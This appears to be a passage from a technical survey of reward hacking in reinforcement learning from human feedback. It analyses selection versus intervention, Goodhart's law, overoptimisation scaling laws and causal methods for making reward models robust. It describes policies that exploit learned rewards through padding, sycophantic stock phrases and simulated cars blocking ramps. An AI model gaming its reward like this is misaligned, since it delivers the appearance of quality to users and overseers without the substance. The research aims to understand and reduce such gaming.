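Fokoué suggests randomly assigned templates that fix the format of a response independently of its content. Random assignment keeps the templates unrelated to any hidden cause, but they seem to fail the other two requirements for an instrument. A template that leaves the content alone doesn't change its quality, so the denominator of the instrumental-variable estimate is close to zero, and raters who like lists will react to the format itself as well as to quality. Fokoué's diagram also lacks a path from the response to the true preference. Taken literally, this implies that no response could satisfy people better than another.

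Random templates would still be useful for measuring how much format alone biases the raters, but not for measuring the value of quality.

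## Is optimising a policy against a reward model an intervention?

Answers in a preference dataset are long for many reasons, such as a question that needs a detailed explanation. After training against a reward model that favours length, answers are long because length scores well. The policy writes the text, so it sets features that the reward model had only observed. Fokoué diagnoses reward hacking in these terms, arguing that the reward model learns which surface features go together with preference, and the policy then produces longer, more formatted and more confident answers without affecting what people want. If so, optimisation breaks the link between length and quality, as padding did in the earlier example, and reward hacking is the same kind of causal error as braking because the brake light is on.

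This argument holds for the answer as a whole, because the policy chooses it. But every answer has many features, and choosing a different answer changes them together. Intervening on length alone would mean making an answer longer without changing its informativeness. Whether optimisation does this depends on the method, and for two standard methods a short calculation shows whether it does.

### Reweighting the reference policy

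Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers from the reference policy. For a given prompt, let F(r) be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below r. An answer with score r wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, so, ignoring ties, best-of-n produces it with probability

(probability under the reference policy) × n × F(r)ⁿ⁻¹.

The exact optimum under a KL penalty with weight β uses the factor exp(r/β) instead, up to a constant for each prompt. For a given prompt, both methods multiply an answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that depends only on the learned reward, so two answers with the same reward gain or lose probability in the same proportion.

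The average true reward of the answers with a given score is

sum of (reference probability × factor × true reward) / sum of (reference probability × factor),

where both sums run over the answers with that score. The factor is the same in every term and cancels, which leaves the average under the reference policy. Optimisation changes how often each score occurs, but not the average true reward at that score. In the terms of Manheim and Garrabrant, this is selection. An intervention on length would change the average, because padded answers would join those that are long for a good reason.

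In the example with informative answers, 78% of the long answers and 42% of the short ones were good. Half of all answers were long, and 60% were good overall. Suppose that the learned reward depends only on length and that optimisation makes 91% of answers long. If it does so by reweighting, the share of good answers rises to

0.91 × 0.78 + 0.09 × 0.42 = 0.75.

If the policy reaches 91% by padding short answers, the share stays at 60%.

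The result applies to each prompt separately. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers to prompt A get the top score, and 90% of those are good. For prompt B, a tenth of the answers get the top score, and 50% of those are good. Across both prompts, 83% of top-scoring answers are good. If strong optimisation gives every answer the top score, this figure drops to 70%, although it has not changed for either prompt. A graph that pools prompts can therefore make it look as if selection has broken the correlation between score and quality.

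The derivation also assumes that the policy controls the whole outcome. This is true for text, because the answer consists entirely of word fragments the model generates, but not for a trading program, whose results depend partly on chance events whose probabilities the policy can't change.

### Quality and a spurious feature

Let q be the quality of an answer and s a spurious feature such as length. Among the reference policy's answers to a prompt, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The learned reward equals s, and the penalty weight β is 0.5.

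The optimum multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(s/0.5), or exp(2s). The bell curve for s is proportional to exp(−s²/2), and

exp(−s²/2) × exp(2s) = constant × exp(−(s − 2)²/2),

so the whole curve moves up by 2. The average quality at each value of s is 0.6s, both before and after. Quality therefore rises by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, even though the reward model ignores it completely. Adding 2 to s in every answer directly would leave q unchanged.

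Now suppose that the true reward is q − 0.8s, perhaps because extra length costs readers time. For shifts like these, the KL divergence is

(Δq² + Δs² − 1.2 × Δq × Δs) / 1.28,

where Δq and Δs are the changes in the two averages.

| | Change in s | Change in q | Change in true reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum under the penalty | +2 | +1.2 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| Setting s higher directly | +2 | 0 | −1.6 | 3.125 |

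Selection causes a quarter of the fall in true reward. That part of the fall would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the score and the true reward have a correlation of −0.24 under the reference policy. If the correlation were positive and the average true reward rose linearly with the score, selection could only raise the true reward. With a positive correlation, reward hacking would require either that the average true reward fell at high scores or that training did something other than select.

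Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a more general formula for a learned reward that mixes quality and a spurious feature, αq + (1 − α)s. The optimum multiplies the probability of each quality level q by

exp(αq/β) × (average of exp((1 − α)s/β) among reference answers of quality q).

In the example, α is 0 and the second factor is proportional to exp(1.2q), which raises average quality by 1.2. If better answers tended to have less of the spurious feature, this factor would fall as q rises, and optimisation would make answers worse.

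### Why a KL penalty can favour real improvement

Setting s directly also does worse on the policy's own objective, the learned reward minus the penalty. It scores 2 − 0.5 × 3.125 = 0.44, while the optimum scores 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The penalty for setting s directly is larger because the reference policy seldom combines a high s with ordinary quality.

Research on strategic classification, which studies how people adapt to the rules used to judge them, contains the same idea. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) considers a company that favours job applicants with many contributions to open-source software. If contributing builds skill, applicants who contribute more become better engineers, which the paper calls improvement. If skilled people merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions don't make applicants more skilled, and the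 rule encourages gaming.

A rule based on a non-causal feature might seem bound to encourage gaming, but Miller and colleagues give a counterexample. It has the same chain of cause, target and effect as the regression that introduced invariant risk minimization. The rule rewards only Z, an effect of the target Y. A person who raises the cause X by a and Z by b pays a cost of

½ × (C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²).

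With C₁₁ = 1, C₁₂ = −0.5 and C₂₂ = 1.25, the best response raises X by 0.5 and Z by 1, and Y rises by 0.5 because X causes it. A negative C₁₂ means that raising both together takes less effort than the sum of raising each alone. If C₁₂ were zero, the person would change only Z, and Y would stay the same. The KL divergence in the Gaussian example also has a negative cross term, −1.2 × Δq × Δs, because quality and the spurious feature are correlated under the reference policy.

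Miller and colleagues also prove that any general procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a causal discovery problem. Selecting among texts avoids this problem because quality is a property of the text itself. A policy that selects an already good answer has produced a good answer, whereas an applicant who submits a skilled person's application does not become skilled.

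*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) separates causal, non-causal and unobserved features, and its learner has to anticipate how people will change their features and how those changes will affect their outcomes. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that people often change an observed feature by changing hidden ones, so it may be meaningless to call the observed feature causal or non-causal. Answer length is an example, since both added facts and padding increase it.

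### Overoptimisation by selection alone

Besides causal Goodhart, Manheim and Garrabrant name three variants of Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, the goal improves less than the measure because the two correlate imperfectly, as when the score rises by 2 and quality by only 1.2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a team that drafts basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between measure and goal that held in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure on purpose.

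The overoptimisation curves that Gao and colleagues published in 2022 help to tell these apart. The model that stood in for the true reward had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its judgements had between 3 million and 3 billion. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward, measured from its starting value, followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
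reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d),

with separate constants a and b for each method and reward model. By these formulas, the true reward under best-of-n is back at its starting value at four times the KL of the peak, and under reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it in an experiment with n up to 60,000. The KL of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so this extended the range from about 6 to 10.

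Best-of-n is the selection described above, and every answer it returns comes from the unmodified starting policy. Optimisation therefore can't have caused the later fall in true reward by breaking a correlation. Under the starting policy, the highest-scoring answers to at least some prompts must already have been worse than answers with somewhat lower scores.

Gao and colleagues gave a compatible explanation. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward would always rise with the score, so regressional Goodhart alone can't produce a peak. They attributed the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. They also discussed the case in which informativeness makes answers both longer and better, and expected it to look like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. The Gaussian example behaves this way, with quality rising by 60%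 of the increase in s.

The top of the range is also where a reward model has the least evidence. Best-of-n with n = 1,000 typically returns an answer from about the top thousandth for its prompt. In their main experiment on reward model size, Gao and colleagues trained on 90,000 comparisons. If each comparison contained two new answers, about 180 training answers would come from the top thousandth and only about three from the top sixty-thousandth. The reward model's scores for such answers depend largely on how it extrapolates from more ordinary ones.

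More training data therefore helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how the number of comparisons limits the gain. In their model, each answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A policy with KL divergence K that learned from M comparisons can gain at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

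where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. At first the KL budget limits the gain. Beyond a KL of about ln(pM), a larger budget can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are best.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak true reward depends on the amount of training data. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The reward models then selected from 8,192 reference answers to each of 128 new prompts. With noise-free labels, the peak true reward rose almost linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, and √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of its variation. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted nearly as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth is slow either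 way. The 500-fold increase in data raised √(ln M) by only 40%. All of these tests used best-of-n or direct reweighting of sampled answers, so the law may not carry over to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

True reward also rises and then falls when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on length. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

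### Errors with heavy tails

Selection can also fail because of rare, enormous errors in the learned reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

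Suppose that under the reference policy an answer scores above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy produces such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Each of these answers scores more than t, so together they add about 10 points or more to the average. For t = 1,000, the new policy gives them 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. For t = 1,000,000, it gives them once in 100,000 answers, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003. If error in the reward model accounts for these scores, the true reward hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. If the tail were light, with probability e⁻ᵗ instead of 1/t³, the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

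Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for simple selection that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to where it started, because an extreme score is almost always due to an extreme error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form occurs.

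If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has variance 4 for answers with true reward between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. A very high score then almost always belongs to an answer with a large error, so the average true reward of answers scoring above a threshold can't grow beyond about 1, however high the threshold.

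Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of ordinary answers from a chat model looked roughly normal, although one of the tests on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for strange token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points. This suggests that heavy tails did not cause the declines that Gao and colleagues observed, but it does not rule out heavy tails, because far more sequences exist than anyone could search. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward models' errors depend on the quality of the answer, with the highest-scoring errors occurring in answers that people would dislike.

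A reward with an upper limit prevents the catastrophic case, but Kwa and colleagues warn that the limit can create a new error if extreme outcomes matter. For example, capping a trading program's reward removes its incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Where real training departs from selection

Selection preserves the relationship between score and quality under the reference policy, which may differ from the one in the reward model's training data. Developers often train reward models on comparisons of answers from other models. Suppose q and s have a correlation of 0.6 in those comparisons but are unrelated in the reference policy's answers. The optimum would still raise s by 2, but quality would not rise. The reward model would have learned a real correlation from the comparisons, and optimisation would not have removed that correlation, because it was never present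 in the policy's own answers. Laidlaw and colleagues expect their correlation condition to hold when the training data come from the base policy and the reward model generalises well to similar behaviour.

Reinforcement learning also doesn't reweight whole answers one at a time. It changes parameters that affect many answers at once, and a small change that makes all of them longer may be easier to find than one that makes informative answers more common. Suppose that training in the Gaussian example can only shift s. A shift of t then has a value of

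t − 0.5 × t²/1.28

to the policy, which peaks at 0.64 for t = 1.28. The policy gets 64% of the greatest possible benefit without improving quality, and the true reward q − 0.8s falls by 1.02 instead of 0.4. This change is an intervention on s, and the KL penalty limits its size without preventing it.

Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment suggests that something like this happens. Their learned reward correlated with length at 0.72. If both had followed a normal distribution, the exact optimum would have left 1 − 0.72², or 48%, of the gain in score among answers of equal length. After reinforcement learning, only 2% remained. The normal distribution is a rough assumption, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training relied on length far more than selection would have.

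Gao and colleagues' results are more mixed. The exact optimum has the highest learned reward possible for its KL divergence. Their policies trained by reinforcement learning were far from it, since they needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same learned reward. Most of these runs had no KL penalty, and adding one raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the true reward. Yet the relationship between learned and true reward was similar for reinforcement learning and best-of-n. At a given learned reward, the policies trained by reinforcement learning at first had a lower true reward than best-of-n, but they later reached a higher peak. If training had mostly cut the correlation between learned and true reward, they should have done much worse throughout.

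Training can depart further from selection in robotics, where Tien and colleagues' policies learned behaviour far outside the recorded data. Reweighting can't produce behaviour that never occurs under the reference policy.

### A bound that covers both cases

Laidlaw and colleagues derived a guarantee that doesn't depend on how training changes the policy. Let ρ be the correlation between learned and true reward under the base policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

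gain in true reward ≥ (gain in learned reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ,

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the new policy's average of

(new probability / old probability) − 1.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it penalises very unusual behaviour much less.

In the Gaussian example with quality as the true reward, weak optimisation with β = 2 raises s by 0.5 and quality by 0.3. Here χ² is 0.28, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.12. Raising s by 0.5 directly gives a χ² of 0.48 and a bound of −0.09, which is consistent with the result that quality does not change. Stronger optimisation with β = 0.5 gives a χ² of 53.6 and a bound of −6.4, although quality rises by 1.2. The guarantee is informative only for small changes.

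Laidlaw and colleagues used the bound to design a new penalty and compared it with the KL penalty in several simulated tasks. In the traffic task, the true reward is the negative of total commuting time, but the learner's reward is average speed. Without a penalty, self-driving cars blocked the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely block ramps, and when the self-driving cars did, higher average speed no longer went with shorter journeys.

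The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. The KL penalty compares the two policies' actions in a given situation. The new penalty compares how often they reach each combination of situation and action. The two comparisons are equivalent for a language model that gives a single answer.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
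| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

These are medians of five runs with the best penalty weight for each method, chosen using the true reward, which developers would not have in practice. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the variation between runs for the language model, and clearest for insulin dosing, where the learner's reward put too much weight on saving money. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step and stay close to the base policy in its actions, yet over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Small departures accumulate in much the same way when a cloned policy drives.

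## Do causal and invariant training methods make reward models harder to exploit?

A penalty on the policy limits how far optimisation can go but does not fix flaws in the learned reward. Researchers have also tried to remove those flaws while training the reward model. This requires a way to distinguish spurious features from real reasons for preference. The information needed can come from differences between data environments, a measurement of the spurious feature, extra training comparisons or assumptions about the model's internal representation. If that information is wrong or incomplete, the method may leave the bias in place or remove something useful.

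### Different experts as data environments

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applies invariant risk minimization to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. In the version used for robots, one network learns to distinguish the experts' behaviour from a policy's, while the policy learns to imitate the experts. The network's output serves as the learned reward. Pooling demonstrations from several experts can make this reward reflect their personal habits, so the paper treats each expert as a data environment and adds the IRMv1 penalty for each one.

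For a simpler case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, they prove that the penalty for expert e equals

‖average features of expert e's paths − average features of the model's paths‖²,

where the model's paths are those that the learned reward makes likely. Suppose that three experts cross a grid to the same goal by different routes. The feature "took the upper route" averages 1 for one expert and 0 for the others, so no single model average can match all three. "Reached the goal" averages 1 for everyone and incurs no penalty.

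For the robot tests, they varied the demonstrations by adding random noise to a trained policy's actions. They learned a reward from ten demonstrations per robot, changed the robot's body mass, and trained new policies from scratch on the learned reward. The table shows the true reward for one of three learning algorithms. The smoothness penalty limits how sharply the reward can change between similar inputs and uses no information about the experts.

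| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,788 | 5,108 |

On Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty accounted for most or all of the improvement, so much of the benefit there may come from regularisation in general. With the other two algorithms, the invariance penalty had the highest average on every robot, though results varied widely between runs. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty's weight separately for each robot, which would be difficult without a true reward to check against.

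The method requires experts who share a goal but differ in their habits, and a record of which expert gave each demonstration. With preference data, the annotators could take the place of the experts, but the method would again fail to detect a bias they all share.

### Making scores independent of a known feature

The method in *Beyond Reward Hacking* needs only one pool of data, but someone has to name and measure the spurious feature. To counter length bias, Wang and colleagues sort the answers into bands by length and add

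λ × sum over all pairs of bands of MMD(scores in one band, scores in the other)

to the training loss. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ. The unconditional version compares all the answers in each band, while the conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

Equal score distributions across length bands don't guarantee that length has no effect on the score. Suppose half the answers in every length band are lists and half are prose, and a reward model gives 1 point to long prose and short lists and 0 to everything else. Half the answers in each band score 1, so the unconditional penalty is zero, yet padding any short answer until it counts as long changes its score by a full point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence from a feature is necessary but not sufficient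 for the score to be unaffected by it.

They tested the method by training policies with reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. With an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. The users in these prompts had suggested the correct answer, so the test measured how much the policy relied on a stock phrase, not whether it would agree with users' mistakes.

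In another experiment, the policy had to classify reviews as positive or negative, and every positive example mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table gives simple averages over three concepts per dataset. Bias is the average strength of the policy's preference for one label, in either direction, when the concept appears.

| Reviews | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: unconditional | Accuracy: conditional | Bias: ordinary | Bias: unconditional | Bias: conditional |
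|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.6% | 97.4% | 98.4% | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Films (IMDB) | 74.1% | 87.9% | 59.1% | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Shoes (Amazon) | 63.2% | 61.8% | 83.3% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional version always had the lowest bias, but on film reviews its accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. A policy that guesses has no bias towards a concept, so a lower bias score alone is not evidence of a better reward. The unconditional version did much better than the conditional one on film reviews but much worse on shoe reviews. All three datasets had the same kind of planted correlation, so a developer could hardly have used a causal diagram to choose between the two versions.

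Reducing one bias can also increase another. Wang and colleagues applied the penalty to 60 groups of demographic terms and measured discrimination in hypothetical decisions, such as who should get a kidney transplant. The conditional version reduced overall measured discrimination from 0.121 to 0.084. When the prompt only implied the person's characteristics, the effect of age fell from 0.261 to 0.060, but the effect of gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264.

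Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, remove length differently. Their reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and learns to predict preferences from the sum. An additional loss,

|correlation of the quality score with length| − correlation of the length score with length,

pushes everything related to length into the second output. Developers then discard that output and use only the quality score for reinforcement learning. Because language models that act as judges may also favour length, the researchers varied the training settings and compared the best scores at each answer length. ODIN's policies did better at a given length than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the latter also had a length penalty, a cap on the reward and a larger search over settings.

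ODIN's advantage over an ordinary reward model depends on whether the evaluation corrects for length. In a later comparison by Liu and colleagues, a policy trained with ODIN had a win rate of 48.3% after a statistical correction for length, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. Without the correction, the ODIN policy had the lower win rate, 37.1% against 41.1%.

Removing length also discards useful information when length helps predict quality. In the earlier example, quality q and a spurious feature s followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6. The part of quality that is uncorrelated with s is q − 0.6s. The table compares three learned rewards when the optimised policy has a KL divergence of 2 from the reference policy.

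| Learned reward | Change in q | Change in s |
|---|---|---|
| s | +1.2 | +2 |
| q | +2 | +1.2 |
| q − 0.6s | +1.6 | 0 |

Decorrelation is better than rewarding length, but it loses a fifth of the improvement in quality that an accurate reward would bring. If readers dislike length itself, so that the true reward is q − 0.8s, the decorrelated reward is the best of the three. The right amount of correction therefore depends on how much people dislike length, which the method doesn't estimate.

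### Adding comparisons to the training data

RRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, doesn't require a list of spurious features. For each prompt, it adds the preferred and rejected answers from two other prompts. Each of the prompt's own two answers is labeled as better than each of the four added answers, which gives eight new comparisons. The added answers are labeled as tied with one another, which gives six more.

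Suppose that bold text appears in 30% of preferred answers and 10% of rejected ones. In each of the eight new comparisons with a winner, one of the prompt's own answers beats a borrowed one. The winners and the losers both include equal numbers of originally preferred and rejected answers, so bold text appears in 20% of each group and no longer predicts the winner.

The original comparisons stay in the training data, and bold text still predicts the winner there. A flexible model can therefore still learn to reward bold text, although Liu and colleagues argue that the enlarged dataset removes the influence of such artifacts altogether. Suppose a reward model gives 5 points to any relevant answer, 1 more if that answer has bold text, and 0 to anything irrelevant. This model fits every new label and still favours bold text wherever a policy could exploit it.

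RRM reduced some biases in practice. Liu and colleagues added only those new comparisons that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong or was unsure about, which enlarged the dataset from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the length-corrected win rate was 62.8% with RRM and 40.5% with the ordinary model. The chosen answers averaged 1,770 characters with RRM and 2,992 with the ordinary model.

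*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later repeated part of the test on RewardBench, using RRM as a baseline for their own methods. The table shows how RRM changed accuracy, in percentage points, for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B. A pairwise model reads both answers together, while a Bradley–Terry model scores each one separately.

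| Test of RRM | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, pairwise | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, pairwise | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Bradley–Terry | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| Lu and colleagues, Bradley–Terry | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |

Performance on difficult chat questions improves in every test, but safety and reasoning improve in some tests and worsen in others. The tests used different training data, and Lu and colleagues had to adapt the method because the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for ties. One possible reason for the losses on safety is that good refusals often read much the same whatever the request. RRM trains the reward model to value the features that connect an answer to its prompt, and a standard refusal has few of them.

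Srivastava and colleagues' method, CROME, adds comparisons that a language model writes. The language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the better version gets the label "preferred". Finally, CROME places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. These ties are meant to offset side effects of the rewriting, such as a clearer answer also becoming longer. For a tie, the loss is

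−½ × [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The loss is smallest when d is zero.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the writer, CROME raised the pairwise model's average RewardBench accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%, while RRM reached 82.5%. When reward models picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. Srivastava and colleagues also report that CROME's choices were more often correct on school mathematics problems, which were graded against an answer key instead of by GPT-4.

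A theorem supports the approach for an idealised case in which each rewrite changes exactly one quality. In that case, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. Real rewrites are less precise, and the method depends on how well the language model producing them identifies quality. If that model treats a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, the reward model will learn the same error from its rewrites. Rewrites from a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, still raised average accuracy to 85.2%, so the benefit did not depend on one particular model.

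### Dividing the model's representation

Other methods are designed to isolate the relevant information inside the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the model's internal representation of an answer into a causal and a non-causal part, and computes the score from the causal part alone. An adversarial network learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while training changes that part to make those predictions fail. Another network reconstructs the original representation from both parts, which prevents the model from discarding information. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold.

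CausalRM needs no list of spurious features, but it may keep a spurious feature in its causal part if that feature predicts the labels. One experiment added a stock phrase to 80% of preferred training answers and 20% of rejected ones, then tested the reward models on data where the phrase was equally common among preferred and rejected answers. An ordinary reward model trained with the phrase was on average 11.4 points less accurate on the original two test sets than one trained without it. CausalRM's accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

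In the earlier mathematics test, the policy trained with CausalRM gave the correct final answer to 74.0% of problems, only slightly more than the policy trained with GoalRM. GoalRM has no separate causal part, so most of the improvement over an ordinary reward model is possible without one. InfoRM, which limits the information in its representation but doesn't divide it, produced by far the worst policy. Yet it was the second most robust model in the stock-phrase test, losing 4.0 points. That test used dialogues, so the two results don't conflict, but a reward model's robustness to one planted phrase is a poor guide to how a policy trained with it will perform on another task.

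Lu and colleagues estimate relevance by trying to reconstruct the prompt from the answer. They trained a linear decoder on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, so that features peculiar to one answer would tend to average out. The decoder's error, e, is small when the answer reveals what the prompt was about. They put this error into the training loss in such a way that the resulting score is, in theory,

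ordinary score − k × e,

where k sets the strength of the correction. The error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of tests. It did not distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, with an accuracy of 48.7%. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the error adds information that preference labels lack, but it also means that the error says little about which of two relevant answers is better.

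RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. When the reward models picked the best of eight answers, the length-corrected win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the uncorrected rate stayed at 41.0%. Accuracy on safety questions fell by 1.5 points, even though Lu and colleagues had switched off the correction for extreme cases. They explain that a safe answer to a harmful prompt has to depart from the request.

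Ng and colleagues offer the strongest theoretical guarantees, but their experiments are small. Their method trains a network to compress each text into two sets of hidden variables, one of which must be independent of a measured spurious feature. A reward model then learns from that set alone. They tested the method on shoe reviews in which colour or size was linked to the label, and varied the strength of the link in the test data. Its worst-case accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. They also tested Wang and colleagues' penalty, which reached 34%.

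Separating the two sets of hidden variables may explain only a small part of this gain. A reward model that used both sets was 55% accurate in the worst case, so compressing the text produced most of the improvement. Separation had a clearer effect on bias, which averaged 0.42 with both sets and 0.15 with the supposedly unbiased set.

### The hardest test each method has faced

The table lists the information each method requires and the hardest test reported for it. Best-of-n is a weaker test than reinforcement learning because it can only choose among answers the original policy generates.

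| Method | Knowledge it needs | Ordinary reward model → new method | Most demanding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovinnikov and colleagues | Which expert gave each demonstration | True reward on Walker2d: −3 → 4,163 | Reinforcement learning, known true reward |
| Wang and colleagues, conditional | A measured spurious feature | Accuracy on shoe reviews: 63.2% → 83.3%; on film reviews: 74.1% → 59.1% | Reinforcement learning, true labels |
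| CausalRM | No list, but assumes the two parts separate correctly | Correct mathematics answers: 67.8% → 74.0% | Reinforcement learning, true answers |
| *ODIN* | Length | Higher scores at equal length | Reinforcement learning, language model and human raters as judges |
| RRM | Which prompt each answer belongs to | Corrected win rate: 40.5% → 62.8% | Best-of-64, and a policy trained on pairs the reward model had labelled; language model as judge |
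| CROME | A language model that can judge and edit quality | RewardBench accuracy: 81.2% → 87.8% | Best-of-n, with a judge and with true answers |
| Lu and colleagues | Several answers per prompt | Corrected win rate: 48.3% → 49.9% | Best-of-8, language model as judge |
| Ng and colleagues | A measured spurious feature | Worst-case accuracy: 31% → 60% | Held-out comparisons only |

Only the first three tests listed combine reinforcement learning with a known true reward or known correct answers. In two of them, the researchers had created the variation or bias that the method was designed to handle. The mathematics test is the closest to ordinary use, and CausalRM beat the best alternative there by 1.5 points. The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that these methods can make particular biases harder to exploit. It doesn't show that a policy under stronger optimisation wouldn't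 find other biases. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty, for example, had made answers less accurate.

### Using several reward models

Developers can use an ensemble of reward models without first identifying which features are spurious. They train several models and use the average or the lowest of their scores, hoping that the models make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues report that earlier work, including a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

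A short calculation shows why. Suppose that each model's error has a variance of 1 and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of c. The average of K models then has an error variance of

c + (1 − c)/K.

With c = 0.5, five models reduce the variance from 1 to 0.6, but adding more can't bring it below 0.5. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove a shared bias either. If padding an answer raises every model's score by at least 0.2 points, it raises the lowest score by at least that much too. Models that learn from the same comparisons are likely to share such biases, because the same combinations of features are missing from all their data.

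Reward models from different developers may differ more. The five that Fein and colleagues tested scored wordy mathematics solutions differently, so averaging their scores might cancel part of that bias. But all five sometimes favored answers that agreed with users' wrong suggestions, and averaging can't cancel errors in the same direction.

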